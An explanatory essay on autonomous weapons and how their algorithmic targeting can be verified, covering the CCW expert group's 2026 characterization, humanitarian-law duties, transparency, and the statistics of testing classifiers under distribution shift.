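# Autonomous weapons and the verification of algorithmic targeting

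## What is an autonomous weapon, and what is there to verify?

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without intervention by a human operator. A person activates it, usually after setting the area, the period and the kind of target. Sensors and software then determine which object the weapon strikes and when. Navies have used such weapons against incoming missiles since about 1980. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

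The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons broadly. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if readings of heat, shape, speed, sound or radio emissions trigger an attack when they match a target profile. A target profile is a general description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of a class of vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or precisely when and where. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet this definition. A landmine is a crude example. Other examples are the automatic guns that defend warships and some loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack.

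Militaries have so far kept most of these weapons within narrow limits. The weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, according to the ICRC, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The Dutch peace organisation PAX pointed out in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the older defensive systems also had simple target profiles. An operator who sits near a gun that fires at projectiles in the sky has a fair idea of what will trigger it. Operators find this harder to know with newer systems, which move around, cooperate in swarms and use more complex target recognition.

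### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly six steps. A person or machine finds an object, identifies it, tracks it, selects it for attack, engages it (applies force to it) and assesses the result. NATO doctrine has a slightly longer list for urgent targets. For planned attacks, NATO staffs follow a much slower procedure, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, sets out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Analysts describe a candidate target and put it on a list. Others check whether the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. Reviewers decide whether it is a lawful military objective, and staff officers rank it against other targets. Before attacking, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Sari concludes that target selection is a series of filters with no single moment of choice, and that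 a machine could in principle take over any of them.

"The software selects the target" can mean several things. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* quotes an older ICRC definition in which "select" covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. It helps to ask who or what performs each step.

| Step | Remotely controlled weapon | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
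| Find | Operator, watching a sensor feed | Software, searching through large amounts of data | Software, inside an area that people set |
| Identify | Operator | Software proposes, an analyst confirms | Software, by comparison with a target profile |
| Track | Operator, often with software | Software | Software |
| Select | Operator | Software recommends or ranks, a human decides | Software, within a category that people chose |
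| Engage | Operator gives the order; software may steer | Humans, using a separate weapon | Software |
| Assess | Operator | Analyst, often with software | Software in some systems, people in others |

Much of the automation in use today is decision support. The US military's Project Maven applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora, according to reports cited by Sari, cross-references phone, image and location data before it produces an alert, for instance to confirm that a flagged telephone is at a particular address. Neither system can fire a weapon. A person makes at least one decision between the system's output and the use of force, though that decision may be reduced to confirming the output.

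An autonomous weapon has no such layer, but it also does less of the earlier work. Typically, people choose a category of target, such as one type of enemy vehicle, and the weapon searches for members of it. Sari considers it unrealistic at present for a deployed weapon to run the whole procedure by itself, from discovery to legal validation. Writers most often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition that forces in Libya reportedly used against retreating fighters in March 2020. A United Nations panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets.

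A common shorthand describes the human's role in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has ordered that particular attack. For example, the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a guidance kit for American bombs, steers a bomb to coordinates that people set beforehand and has no means of choosing between targets. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack unprompted while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun adopted by the US Navy and more than twenty other states, searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement, but its crew can break off the engagement. With the human out of the loop, nobody confirms the individual attack. Once launched, Israel's Harpy loitering munition searches an area for radar emissions, compares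 them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match.

These labels are rough because they describe who can act at the last moment but leave out what that person knows and how much time they have. A supervisor with two seconds to react may have less influence over an attack than someone who sent an unsupervised weapon to an empty stretch of sea.

### Where the system begins and ends

Nobody can check an autonomous weapon without knowing which equipment belongs to it. The closest thing to an agreed answer is in a report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of negotiation. Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target",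 with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operator.

On the day of adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood these words. According to the United Nations transcript, which was generated automatically and has no official status, the characterization depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered wordings based on purpose and not adopted them. A weapon can still fit the characterization if people chose the category of target, but not if they determined the specific target or a specific group of targets, such as one formation they had identified themselves. On that reading, a Harpy that searches for any hostile radar is covered, and a JDAM sent to fixed coordinates is not.

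This works well enough for weapons that come in one casing. Sari's objection, published a month later in EJIL: Talk! as *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), concerns networks. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of that December, used the tighter phrase "functionally integrated combination". Sari takes this to mean that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon. "Operating together" does not include this requirement. The chair answered that the new words carry the same meaning and avoid terms that delegations understood differently.

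Sari doubts it, for a good reason. In a networked force, one sensor may capture the data, an analysis program somewhere else may process it, and a third node may fire. These roles can change from one engagement to the next, so the combination that makes up the autonomous weapon changes too, and it may be impossible to say in advance what it will be. Read literally, the words "capable of" also cover any sensor or program that could contribute to identifying or selecting a target, whether or not it ever does. The treaty rule on new weapons might then require states to conduct a legal review of equipment that nobody would ordinarily call a weapon. On EJIL: Talk!, Sari criticizes the group for leaving unclear whether it intended this breadth, but he does not call the breadth itself a mistake.

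A test engineer who tests only the missile learns little about errors that reach it from a faulty sensor fifty kilometres away. Testing every combination soon becomes unmanageable, since a network of ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight launchers already allows 400 chains with one of each. Decision-support software is also hard to classify. In the view of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an earlier draft of the characterization would not have covered it. That seems right for a program that only reports to an analyst, but it is less obvious for one that reports to an analyst one day and feeds an autonomous launcher the next.

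### How software recognises a target

An engineer can read some target profiles, such as the Harpy's library of radar signatures, entry by entry. Recognising targets in camera images is harder to specify, because a missile launcher on a truck looks different from the front, from above, under a net, in snow and half behind a barn. No programmer can write rules that cover all the resulting patterns of pixels, so engineers have a program learn from examples to tell launchers from other things. They collect thousands of images, the training data, and label each one "launcher" or "not launcher". They feed the images to a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. For each image, the network computes a score between 0 and 1. When the score is too low or too high, the training procedure shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have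 reduced the error. It goes through the images repeatedly until errors become rare. The result is an image classifier in the form of a long list of numbers, and nobody can find its rule for recognising a launcher by reading them.

Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats an object as a match. Suppose the classifier in a loitering munition gives a real launcher a score of 0.93 and a logging truck 0.91. With a threshold of 0.90, the munition attacks both. At 0.92 it attacks only the launcher, and at 0.95 it attacks neither. Raising the threshold generally reduces wrongful attacks but increases missed targets, so the person setting it has to decide which error is worse. Although the score looks like a probability, a classifier may be right far less than 90% of the time when it outputs 0.9.

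### What the law asks of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, are especially relevant to autonomous weapons. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers, before and during an attack, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

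A classifier can help with distinction when the object is military by nature, like a tank or a missile launcher. It does much worse when an object's status depends on its use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service before the strike. The bus's appearance doesn't change when its status does. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection immediately. Proportionality is a separate difficulty, because a launcher's profile contains no information about who is standing next to it.

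Legal views differ on when the attacker has to do this checking. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgments and cannot delegate them to a machine. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the particular target, the commander has to assess every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and period of its activity, which is possible only if both are tightly limited. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack. Nobody has identified that target when the weapon is activated, so the operator cannot fully discharge the duty then, and parts of it must be carried out while the weapon searches. If Sari is right, the software carries out part of what the law requires of an attacker, and examining it becomes part of examining whether the attack was lawful. The ICRC's position puts more weight on the limits the commander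 sets, but a commander can foresee a weapon's possible strikes only if somebody has examined how it behaves.

### Three meanings of verification

An attacker's duty to verify a target applies to a specific object at a specific time. In debates about the weapons themselves, "verification" has three other meanings, and people often use the word in different senses.

In technical verification, the engineers' sense of the term, the developer or a military test organisation checks the system against its stated requirements, by trials or by mathematical proof. The imaginary munition might be required to recognise the launcher on 95 of 100 passes in daylight. The check establishes whether it does, but not whether the requirement was sensible, since a munition could meet it and still attack every logging truck in the district.

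In a legal review, a state assesses its own weapon against international law. Government lawyers ask whether the armed forces could use the weapon lawfully, and under what circumstances and restrictions. They depend on engineers for facts about how it behaves, but a good test result does not settle the legal question, because the same weapon might be lawful over open desert and unlawful over a town.

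In compliance verification, other states, or an international body acting for them, check whether a government keeps to a limit it has agreed to, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The government under inspection may have good reason to hide what the inspectors want to see. The expert group's December 2025 draft had separate provisions on testing and legal review, both to be carried out by each state itself, but none on inspection by others. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record before the final report was adopted that the text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

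### Four properties to look for

A July 2026 draft of the expert group's report required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC noted with approval. These properties are easy to confuse, but a weapon can have one without the others, as the munition with the launcher classifier shows.

Reliability is how consistently a system performs as required. If the munition picks out the launcher on 97 of 100 trial flights, and does about as well each time its makers repeat the trials, it is reliable under the conditions of those trials.

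Predictability is how well people can foresee a weapon's behaviour in given conditions. The valley where a commander now wants to send the munition has deep snow and a sawmill, and the trials had neither, so the 97 per cent figure is little help in foreseeing how the classifier will score a logging truck with snow on its load. A weapon can also be predictable without being reliable. If the munition never detects anything in fog, its users know that it will fail there.

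Suppose the munition destroys a logging truck. The system is traceable if it recorded its inputs, outputs and actions, so that investigators can reconstruct the event. If the munition sent back its images and scores before it exploded, and the launch unit kept the settings and the software version, investigators can establish that the truck scored 0.91 against a threshold of 0.90, and who chose the threshold.

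Explainability is whether people can understand why the system gave that output. The record contains the 0.91 but no reason for it. Perhaps the logs on the truck resembled missile tubes. Perhaps the launchers in the training data appeared in snow more often than the other trucks did, and the classifier had partly learned to recognise snow. To fix the first fault, engineers would need more pictures of logging trucks. To fix the second, they would need pictures of launchers and trucks in the same weather. They cannot tell from the record which fault the classifier has.

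## Why does transparency matter more as autonomy increases?

The operator of a remotely controlled weapon has little need to know why a classifier gave a logging truck a score of 0.91, because she can look at the truck. When software selects the target, nobody looks, so whatever the commander knows about the strike has to come from what somebody learned about the system beforehand. This is the main argument for transparency, which here means that the people responsible for a weapon can find out how it will behave and, if they need to, why. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, participants in international debates use the word to mean explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability, among other things. Much of the disagreement is about which of these a soldier needs.

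### How judgement moves earlier

The argument starts from the ICRC's view that humans must judge, before activating an autonomous weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The ICRC also concludes that each attack legally begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views differ. The reasoning is a little circular, since it derives the start of the attack partly from the premise that humans must judge the attack's lawfulness. The 1996 protocol on mines gives the conclusion some independent support, because it applies several rules about attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, long before anything sets it off.

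When nobody knows the target at activation, the commander can still examine the target profile, the data used to train the software on it, the trial results, and the limits on where, how long and how often the weapon may strike. Each of these replaces something an operator would get by looking. The profile replaces the operator's recognition of the object. The training data and trials replace her sense of whether the light is good enough to trust her eyes. The limits on area and time partly compensate for not being able to see who else is there.

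American officials have reached much the same view from the other side of the policy debate. Ford (2020), in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, written while he was a US assistant secretary of state, gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies on software to combine and interpret the sensor readings, and cannot personally confirm what is there. Ford thinks people accept this partly because programmers and designers put a great deal of judgement into the software. He concludes that the judgement people exercise in developing and deploying a weapon may often matter more for lawfulness than their control over it at any given moment.

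The American delegation to the CCW's expert group has argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement, whereas "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

The ICRC, which wants a treaty, and Ford, who doubts that a ban could work, agree that people can exercise judgement early. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes growing agreement on this point but proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must still be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. This is a useful test. Suppose a commander approves a target profile without knowing that it also fits logging trucks, and the weapon then hits one. The commander did exercise judgement, but that judgement does not explain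 why the truck was hit.

### One road at three levels of autonomy

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy troop carriers on twenty kilometres of road that civilians also use. He has a drone with twelve small guided bombs.

Under remote control, an operator watches the road through the drone's camera and picks each vehicle to strike. The commander must know whether the picture is sharp and current, whether the operator can tell a troop carrier from a bus, who is near the vehicle, and how the bomb's guidance works. Understanding the guidance takes some technical knowledge. The ICRC notes that soldiers who use laser-guided munitions must understand how smoke screens affect them, and those who rely on satellite guidance must account for false signals. But the commander doesn't need to assess how software recognises vehicles, because the operator identifies them.

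At the next level, software marks vehicles in the picture and the operator approves or rejects each one. The commander must also know which objects the software tends to confuse with troop carriers, what it leaves unmarked, and whether the operator has the time and inclination to check. An error at this level can still be harmless. In an example from *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a system wrongly flags a person as armed, but a human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same recogniser were in an autonomous weapon, the mistake could lead to an attack.

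At the third level, the drone flies along the road and bombs whatever matches its profile. Before launching it, the commander must know:

- what the profile consists of, and which civilian vehicles on this road could match it
- how well the sensors and the software work at this hour, in this weather and with this much dust
- how the drone reacts to decoys, jamming and false signals
- who is likely to be on the road at any time before the drone stops, including people who have not yet set out
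- how many bombs it may drop, and whether anyone can call it back

In the ICRC's reading of the law, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against troop carriers launches an indiscriminate attack if he could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The same is true if he doesn't know what else could trigger it, which the ICRC compares to blind firing. If the enemy moves its soldiers in ordinary utility trucks, the ICRC sees a high risk that similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians will set off a strike.

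Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, wants users to understand what falls within a weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody intends to hit. It does not expect every user to be a programmer.

A hypothetical example shows how much the limits matter. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a troop carrier and recognises nine troop carriers in ten. During the four hours the drone is active, 400 civilian vehicles and ten troop carriers use the road. On average, the drone will bomb nine troop carriers and two civilian vehicles. If the commander activates it only for the half hour when he expects the convoy, about 50 civilian vehicles will pass, and he can expect one wrongful strike in every four such missions. Closing the road to civilians first would reduce the expected number to almost zero without anyone learning more about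 the software.

Tight limits can therefore make up for some ignorance about the system, and a commander who wants wider limits has to know more. The calculation also depends entirely on the figure of one in 200, which may be badly wrong if the engineers measured it on a different road.

### Four sources of opacity

The commander may be unable to find out because the learned model is hard to interpret, the information is a military or commercial secret, or the system works too fast or does too much for people to follow.

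A learned model is often called a black box. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses the term for a system when people know its inputs and outputs but cannot see how it turns one into the other. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) adopts this definition and separates two causes: some systems have too many interconnected parts for anyone to work through in practice, while others learn in ways that prevent people from understanding the underlying process at all. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) says it is likely that many existing systems may never be capable of transparency, and predicts that the problem will grow as developers train larger systems on more data.

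Publishing the model would not remove this opacity, because nobody can read its targeting rule from its parameters. A state can instead choose a weapon with a target profile that engineers can read, but it must then give up the targets that only a learned model can recognise.

Data problems make the black box more dangerous. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of UNIDIR's research, lists the most common ones: incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and those the system meets in use. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article on Holland Michel's work, describes an October 2020 demonstration by an executive of a military sensor company. He presented an algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian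 vehicles, but the video marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers used a piece of tape to make the 3 on a 35 mph sign look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85.

Someone noticed these failures, but Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, is more concerned with those that nobody has noticed yet. He considers it inevitable that autonomous systems will fail in ways people cannot anticipate. Soldiers know to watch for a camera confusing trees with people if trials have revealed the problem, but otherwise they have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting. Spazian and colleagues point out that unforeseen failures also make it hard to assign blame. It may not be possible to hold a commander responsible for a specific fault that nobody could have predicted,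 even though the commander knew that all such systems fail sometimes.

Governments choose what to keep secret about their militaries. Firlej and Taeihagh had to base their study of American policy on public documents, and they note that some military rules, such as rules of engagement, are classified. Governments have good reasons to keep a target profile from the enemy, who could use it to build decoys or disguise vehicles. Those reasons don't apply to the commander who launches the weapon or the lawyers who review it. A government can give them access without publishing anything.

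Commercial secrecy arises when a manufacturer keeps its code or training data from its customers. A defence ministry can make access a condition of purchase, and it has the most leverage before it signs the contract. A small country that imports a finished drone may have very little leverage. If the manufacturer built its recogniser on another company's model, it may never have had some of the code or training data to hand over.

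Speed and scale can leave people unable to check a system's outputs, even when each output is clear. Ford notes that the Phalanx naval gun, in automatic mode, can shoot down missiles faster than a sailor could respond. Holland Michel described a less obvious case to Popular Science, in which a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that few civilians are likely to be in an area. Soldiers in a fast-moving fight may have no time to check the report before they act on it.

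A state can slow its system down or cap the number of strikes only where the enemy does not set the pace. When a missile is seconds away from the ship, there is no time for review, but on the road the commander may well be able to wait. If he could feasibly use a weapon that allows a person to intervene, and doing so would reduce civilian harm, the ICRC holds that the law may require him to choose it.

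### Soldiers, mines and error rates

Armies already rely on human soldiers, whose decisions are opaque too. Nobody can look into a soldier's brain to find out why he fired, and his own account may be mistaken. Ford argues that human biases may make people less accurate than machines at some decisions. Wood compares sophisticated AI systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to work with them without a full explanation of their behavior.

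This comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons leaves out some important differences. Armies have thousands of years of experience with how people fail, and other people can imagine most human errors. A soldier who is told that a bus now has children on board understands what follows, even in situations nobody mentioned. Software that works from a fixed profile has no such understanding. The ICRC doubts that these systems could reliably distinguish a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it, because the movements may look similar in sensor data. Drones with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, so one error could be repeated across a thousand of them, while two soldiers who misjudge a truck may do so on different days and for different reasons.

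Part of the objection still holds. Armies can use soldiers without tracing their thoughts, so it is hard to insist that people must be able to follow every internal step of a machine. But people can insist on evidence about how the machine behaves, as armies do with recruits through training and exercises.

Weapons that strike targets their users never saw are also not new. Ford lists sea mines that respond to the sound of an enemy submarine and artillery rounds that scan the ground for the shape of a tank turret. Wood adds that explainability is irrelevant to most existing autonomous weapons because they contain no AI. Anti-missile guns, for example, rely mainly on the speed and heading of approaching objects.

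Ford and Wood are right that an unseen target does not by itself make a weapon unacceptable. But older weapons are easier to judge, since people can usually read their target profiles and the typical targets are military by nature. Mines are also an awkward precedent for reassuring the public. States restricted them in 1980, found the restrictions insufficient, and tightened them in 1996. A year later, a large majority of states chose to ban anti-personnel mines completely.

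The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, weapons that scatter smaller explosives, shows what states have accepted. To be exempt from the ban, a weapon must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. This history supports allowing weapons to strike unseen targets within firm limits, but gives little support to weapons that use a learned target profile and search a wide area.

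Wood's main objection is harder to answer. He argues that users need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and that they can know this without knowing why. He thinks explanations mostly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. Explanations might even do harm, by giving users the impression that an explainable system needs less caution. Suppose the commander can choose between a drone that wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 200 and another that wrongly matches one in 20 but gives a reason for every strike. If both figures hold on his road, he should take the first.

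Trials measure a system's error rate only in the circumstances of the trials, and Spazian and colleagues stress that predictability depends on the surroundings and the user as well as the system. An average error rate can also hide large differences in risk. If nearly all the wrongly matched vehicles were livestock trucks, the drone would be fairly safe on most days but very dangerous on market day, and a commander who knew only the average could not tell the difference. A more detailed description of the errors would be enough to avoid this, without an explanation of the network. But in conditions that nobody has tested, knowing why the software makes its errors may be the best available basis for predicting them.

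So Wood's objection largely holds for users, but it is weaker for the engineers and legal reviewers, who have to say where the test results stop applying. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons unless users can understand, predict and explain their functioning and effects, and it lists weapons with machine learning among those likely to fail this requirement. That suspicion is very broad, and it is most convincing for weapons that continue to learn after activation, because the trials in effect tested a different system. If engineers stop changing a model before the trials, they at least know that they tested the one in the weapon.

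Finally, autonomy may reduce civilian harm. Ford expects many people to see how such technologies can limit unintended harm to civilians, and UNIDIR (2025) thinks that responsible use of military AI could offer new ways to reduce harm. One plausible reason is that a drone has no life to protect, so its makers can have it hold fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier would shoot. Wood assumes that states acting in good faith will choose such cautious settings and accept that their weapons will miss more targets. The ICRC, however, warns in its *Frequently asked questions* that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians.

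Both sides may be right about different weapons, and a lot depends on what would be used instead. On the commander's road, an autonomous drone might well kill fewer civilians than unguided artillery but more than the same drone under remote control. To find out, someone would have to compare strikes made in similar conditions and count the people who died, including those the software misidentified. Governments that want to defend autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds would therefore have to release some of the performance data they have the most reason to keep secret.

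## What can testing show before a system is used?

The commander planned his strike on the road assuming that the drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a troop carrier. Engineers have to measure this error rate before the drone flies. They may have tested the software on too few vehicles to measure it reliably, or on a mix of vehicles unlike the traffic on the road, or they may have tested a version that the drone no longer runs.

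### From stored images to exercises

Testing usually begins with stored images. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of military AI, divides them into four sets. Developers train the network on one set and use a second to adjust the training settings. Developers and testers share a third set, which measures how well the finished network does on images it has not learned from. Testers keep the fourth set to themselves, because developers who can see the test images tend, even with honest intentions, to keep whichever version happens to score best on them. The fourth set must include unfamiliar conditions as well as ordinary ones, and none of its images may appear in the other three.

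A score on stored images measures only the recogniser. To test the rest of the system, engineers repeatedly fly the drone's software through a simulation, such as a virtual valley with trucks in it, in different weather. Simulations that run faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Engineers also run the software at normal speed on the computer that the drone will carry, to check whether it responds in time. They may have had to compress the network to fit that computer, and compression can change the network's behaviour.

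In field trials, the real drone flies over a closed range, where the test team controls what it encounters. A computer can simulate some of the targets and feed them to the drone in flight. In operational trials, which come last, soldiers use the system in an exercise as they would in war, alongside other units and equipment.

A system can pass the official safety reviews and still not be ready for its first test flight. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the mandatory reviews, a team of experts examined how people and software could give the aircraft unsafe commands. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between people and software. The findings led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

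No stage of testing can replace the others. Simulation covers a huge number of situations only because it simplifies each of them, while exercises are realistic but slow and expensive, so a programme can run only a few. Even with every stage combined, testers must infer how a system will behave from a sample of cases. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, call this a weak proof of correctness, in contrast to a mathematical one. Governments can also ignore the results. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the US Air Force deployed the Predator drone although it had failed its operational tests.

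### What a clean record is worth

A munition that completes 300 trials without a failure probably has a low failure rate, but the rate need not be zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can find the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

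If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. With 3,000 such trials, the bound is 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, a system would pass all 300 trials at most one time in twenty. Short demonstrations are therefore weak evidence of reliability. A drone with a failure rate of almost 14% still has a one-in-twenty chance of completing twenty flights without a fault.

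A single failure in testing considerably raises the upper bound on the error rate. If the engineers arrived at "one in 200" by driving 200 civilian vehicles past the drone and counting one mistake, the true rate could be above 2%, more than four times what the commander assumed. To support "below one in 200", they would need about 600 civilian vehicles in a row without a mistake. Field trials cannot establish the rate of rare failures, because showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook warns that many failures with grave consequences are very infrequent.

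The trials must also be independent. Three hundred passes over the same parked launcher on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300, because if the network recognises that launcher in that light, it will probably do so every time. The same goes for 300 consecutive frames from one video.

Above all, the bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If 3,000 trials in summer produce no failures, they support a failure rate below 0.1% only for summer. The guidebook lists temperature, cloud, sun angle, vegetation, snow, other traffic, enemy action and many other factors that can affect an autonomous system, and estimates that these can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Fifteen factors with five settings each make about 30 billion combinations. Statisticians can, for example, choose trials so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, which would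 take only a few dozen trials for those fifteen factors. But such a plan can miss a failure that occurs only when snow, a low sun and a particular paint colour are all present.

### The same classifier on a real road

A test can also mislead when the mix of military and civilian vehicles changes, even if all other conditions stay the same. For example, a classifier might find 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2% of civilian ones. If testers show it 500 of each, about 2% of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. If the army then uses it on a road with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, about half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

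| | Test set | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 980 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 10 | about 20 |
| Share of detections that are military | 98% | about 49% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 96.5% | about 98% |

On the test set, 475 of the 485 detections are correct, but on the road about half of the detections are civilian vehicles. The classifier is no worse, but the road has 49 civilian vehicles for every military one, so a small error rate produces about as many false detections as true ones. If only two of the thousand vehicles were military, more than nine in ten detections would be civilian.

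The Department of Defense's manual calls for test plans to report accuracy, precision and recall. Recall, the share of military vehicles that the classifier finds, stays at 95%. Precision, the share of detections that are right, falls by half. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles classified correctly, rises slightly. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on this road. If a manufacturer advertises accuracy, that may therefore be the least important of the three figures for the people driving there.

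To achieve the test set's 98% precision on the road, the engineers would have to cut wrongful flags from one in 50 civilian vehicles to about one in 2,450. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would require testing the system on more than 7,000 civilian vehicles with no wrongful flags. The commander needs an estimate of the traffic as well as the test report, because precision depends on the mix of vehicles as well as the system's error rates.

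### When the battlefield differs from the test

In practice, the 2% changes with the pictures, although the discussion so far has treated it as constant. Engineers call it distribution shift when a system is used in conditions that differ from those in which they trained and tested it. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) describes such shifts as common in drone imagery, where place, season and sensor all vary.

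*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, measures how camouflage affects the detection of military vehicles. The researchers trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then gave it a single score from 0 to 100 for how accurately it named vehicles and how tightly it drew boxes around them. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most, followed by nets.

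The team then used an image-editing model to paint artificial camouflage onto a quarter of the training photographs and retrained the detector. Its score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, which recovered a little less than half of the loss. On uncamouflaged vehicles it scored 87.7, almost the same as before. A tester who had only photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles would have found the two detectors about equally good, although they were 13 points apart on camouflaged ones.

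The camouflaged test set had only 303 images, mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was usually easy to see. Results from a drone's view could be better or worse. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar armoured vehicles apart, and mistaking one tank for another matters much less than mistaking a bus for a tank. Still, the experiment shows that a good score can fall sharply even if the original test had no faults.

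Moving a system to a new place has a similar effect. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a study involving the US Army Research Laboratory, attribute losses in aerial vehicle detection to differences in road networks, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle. They used generated images to adapt detectors to the new area, which raised detection scores by 4 to 23% over detectors trained only on the original area. The range suggests that some moves barely affect detection while others harm it substantially, and that nobody should try to predict which from geography. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

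Infrared cameras help at night but don't remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds that infrared drone images differ substantially between datasets, and even within them, because of weather, altitude, place and time of day.

Testing in all these conditions is difficult because images of them are often missing. Collecting and labelling images in bad weather is expensive and hard to control, as *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) notes about data for detecting drones, so existing collections often cover it poorly. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) found that a collection of military drone images lacked varied conditions, so they created thermal, night-vision and obscured versions. Such artificial images are useful for finding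 weaknesses but are poorer evidence of reliability, since a colour photograph that software has made to look thermal contains no measurement of heat.

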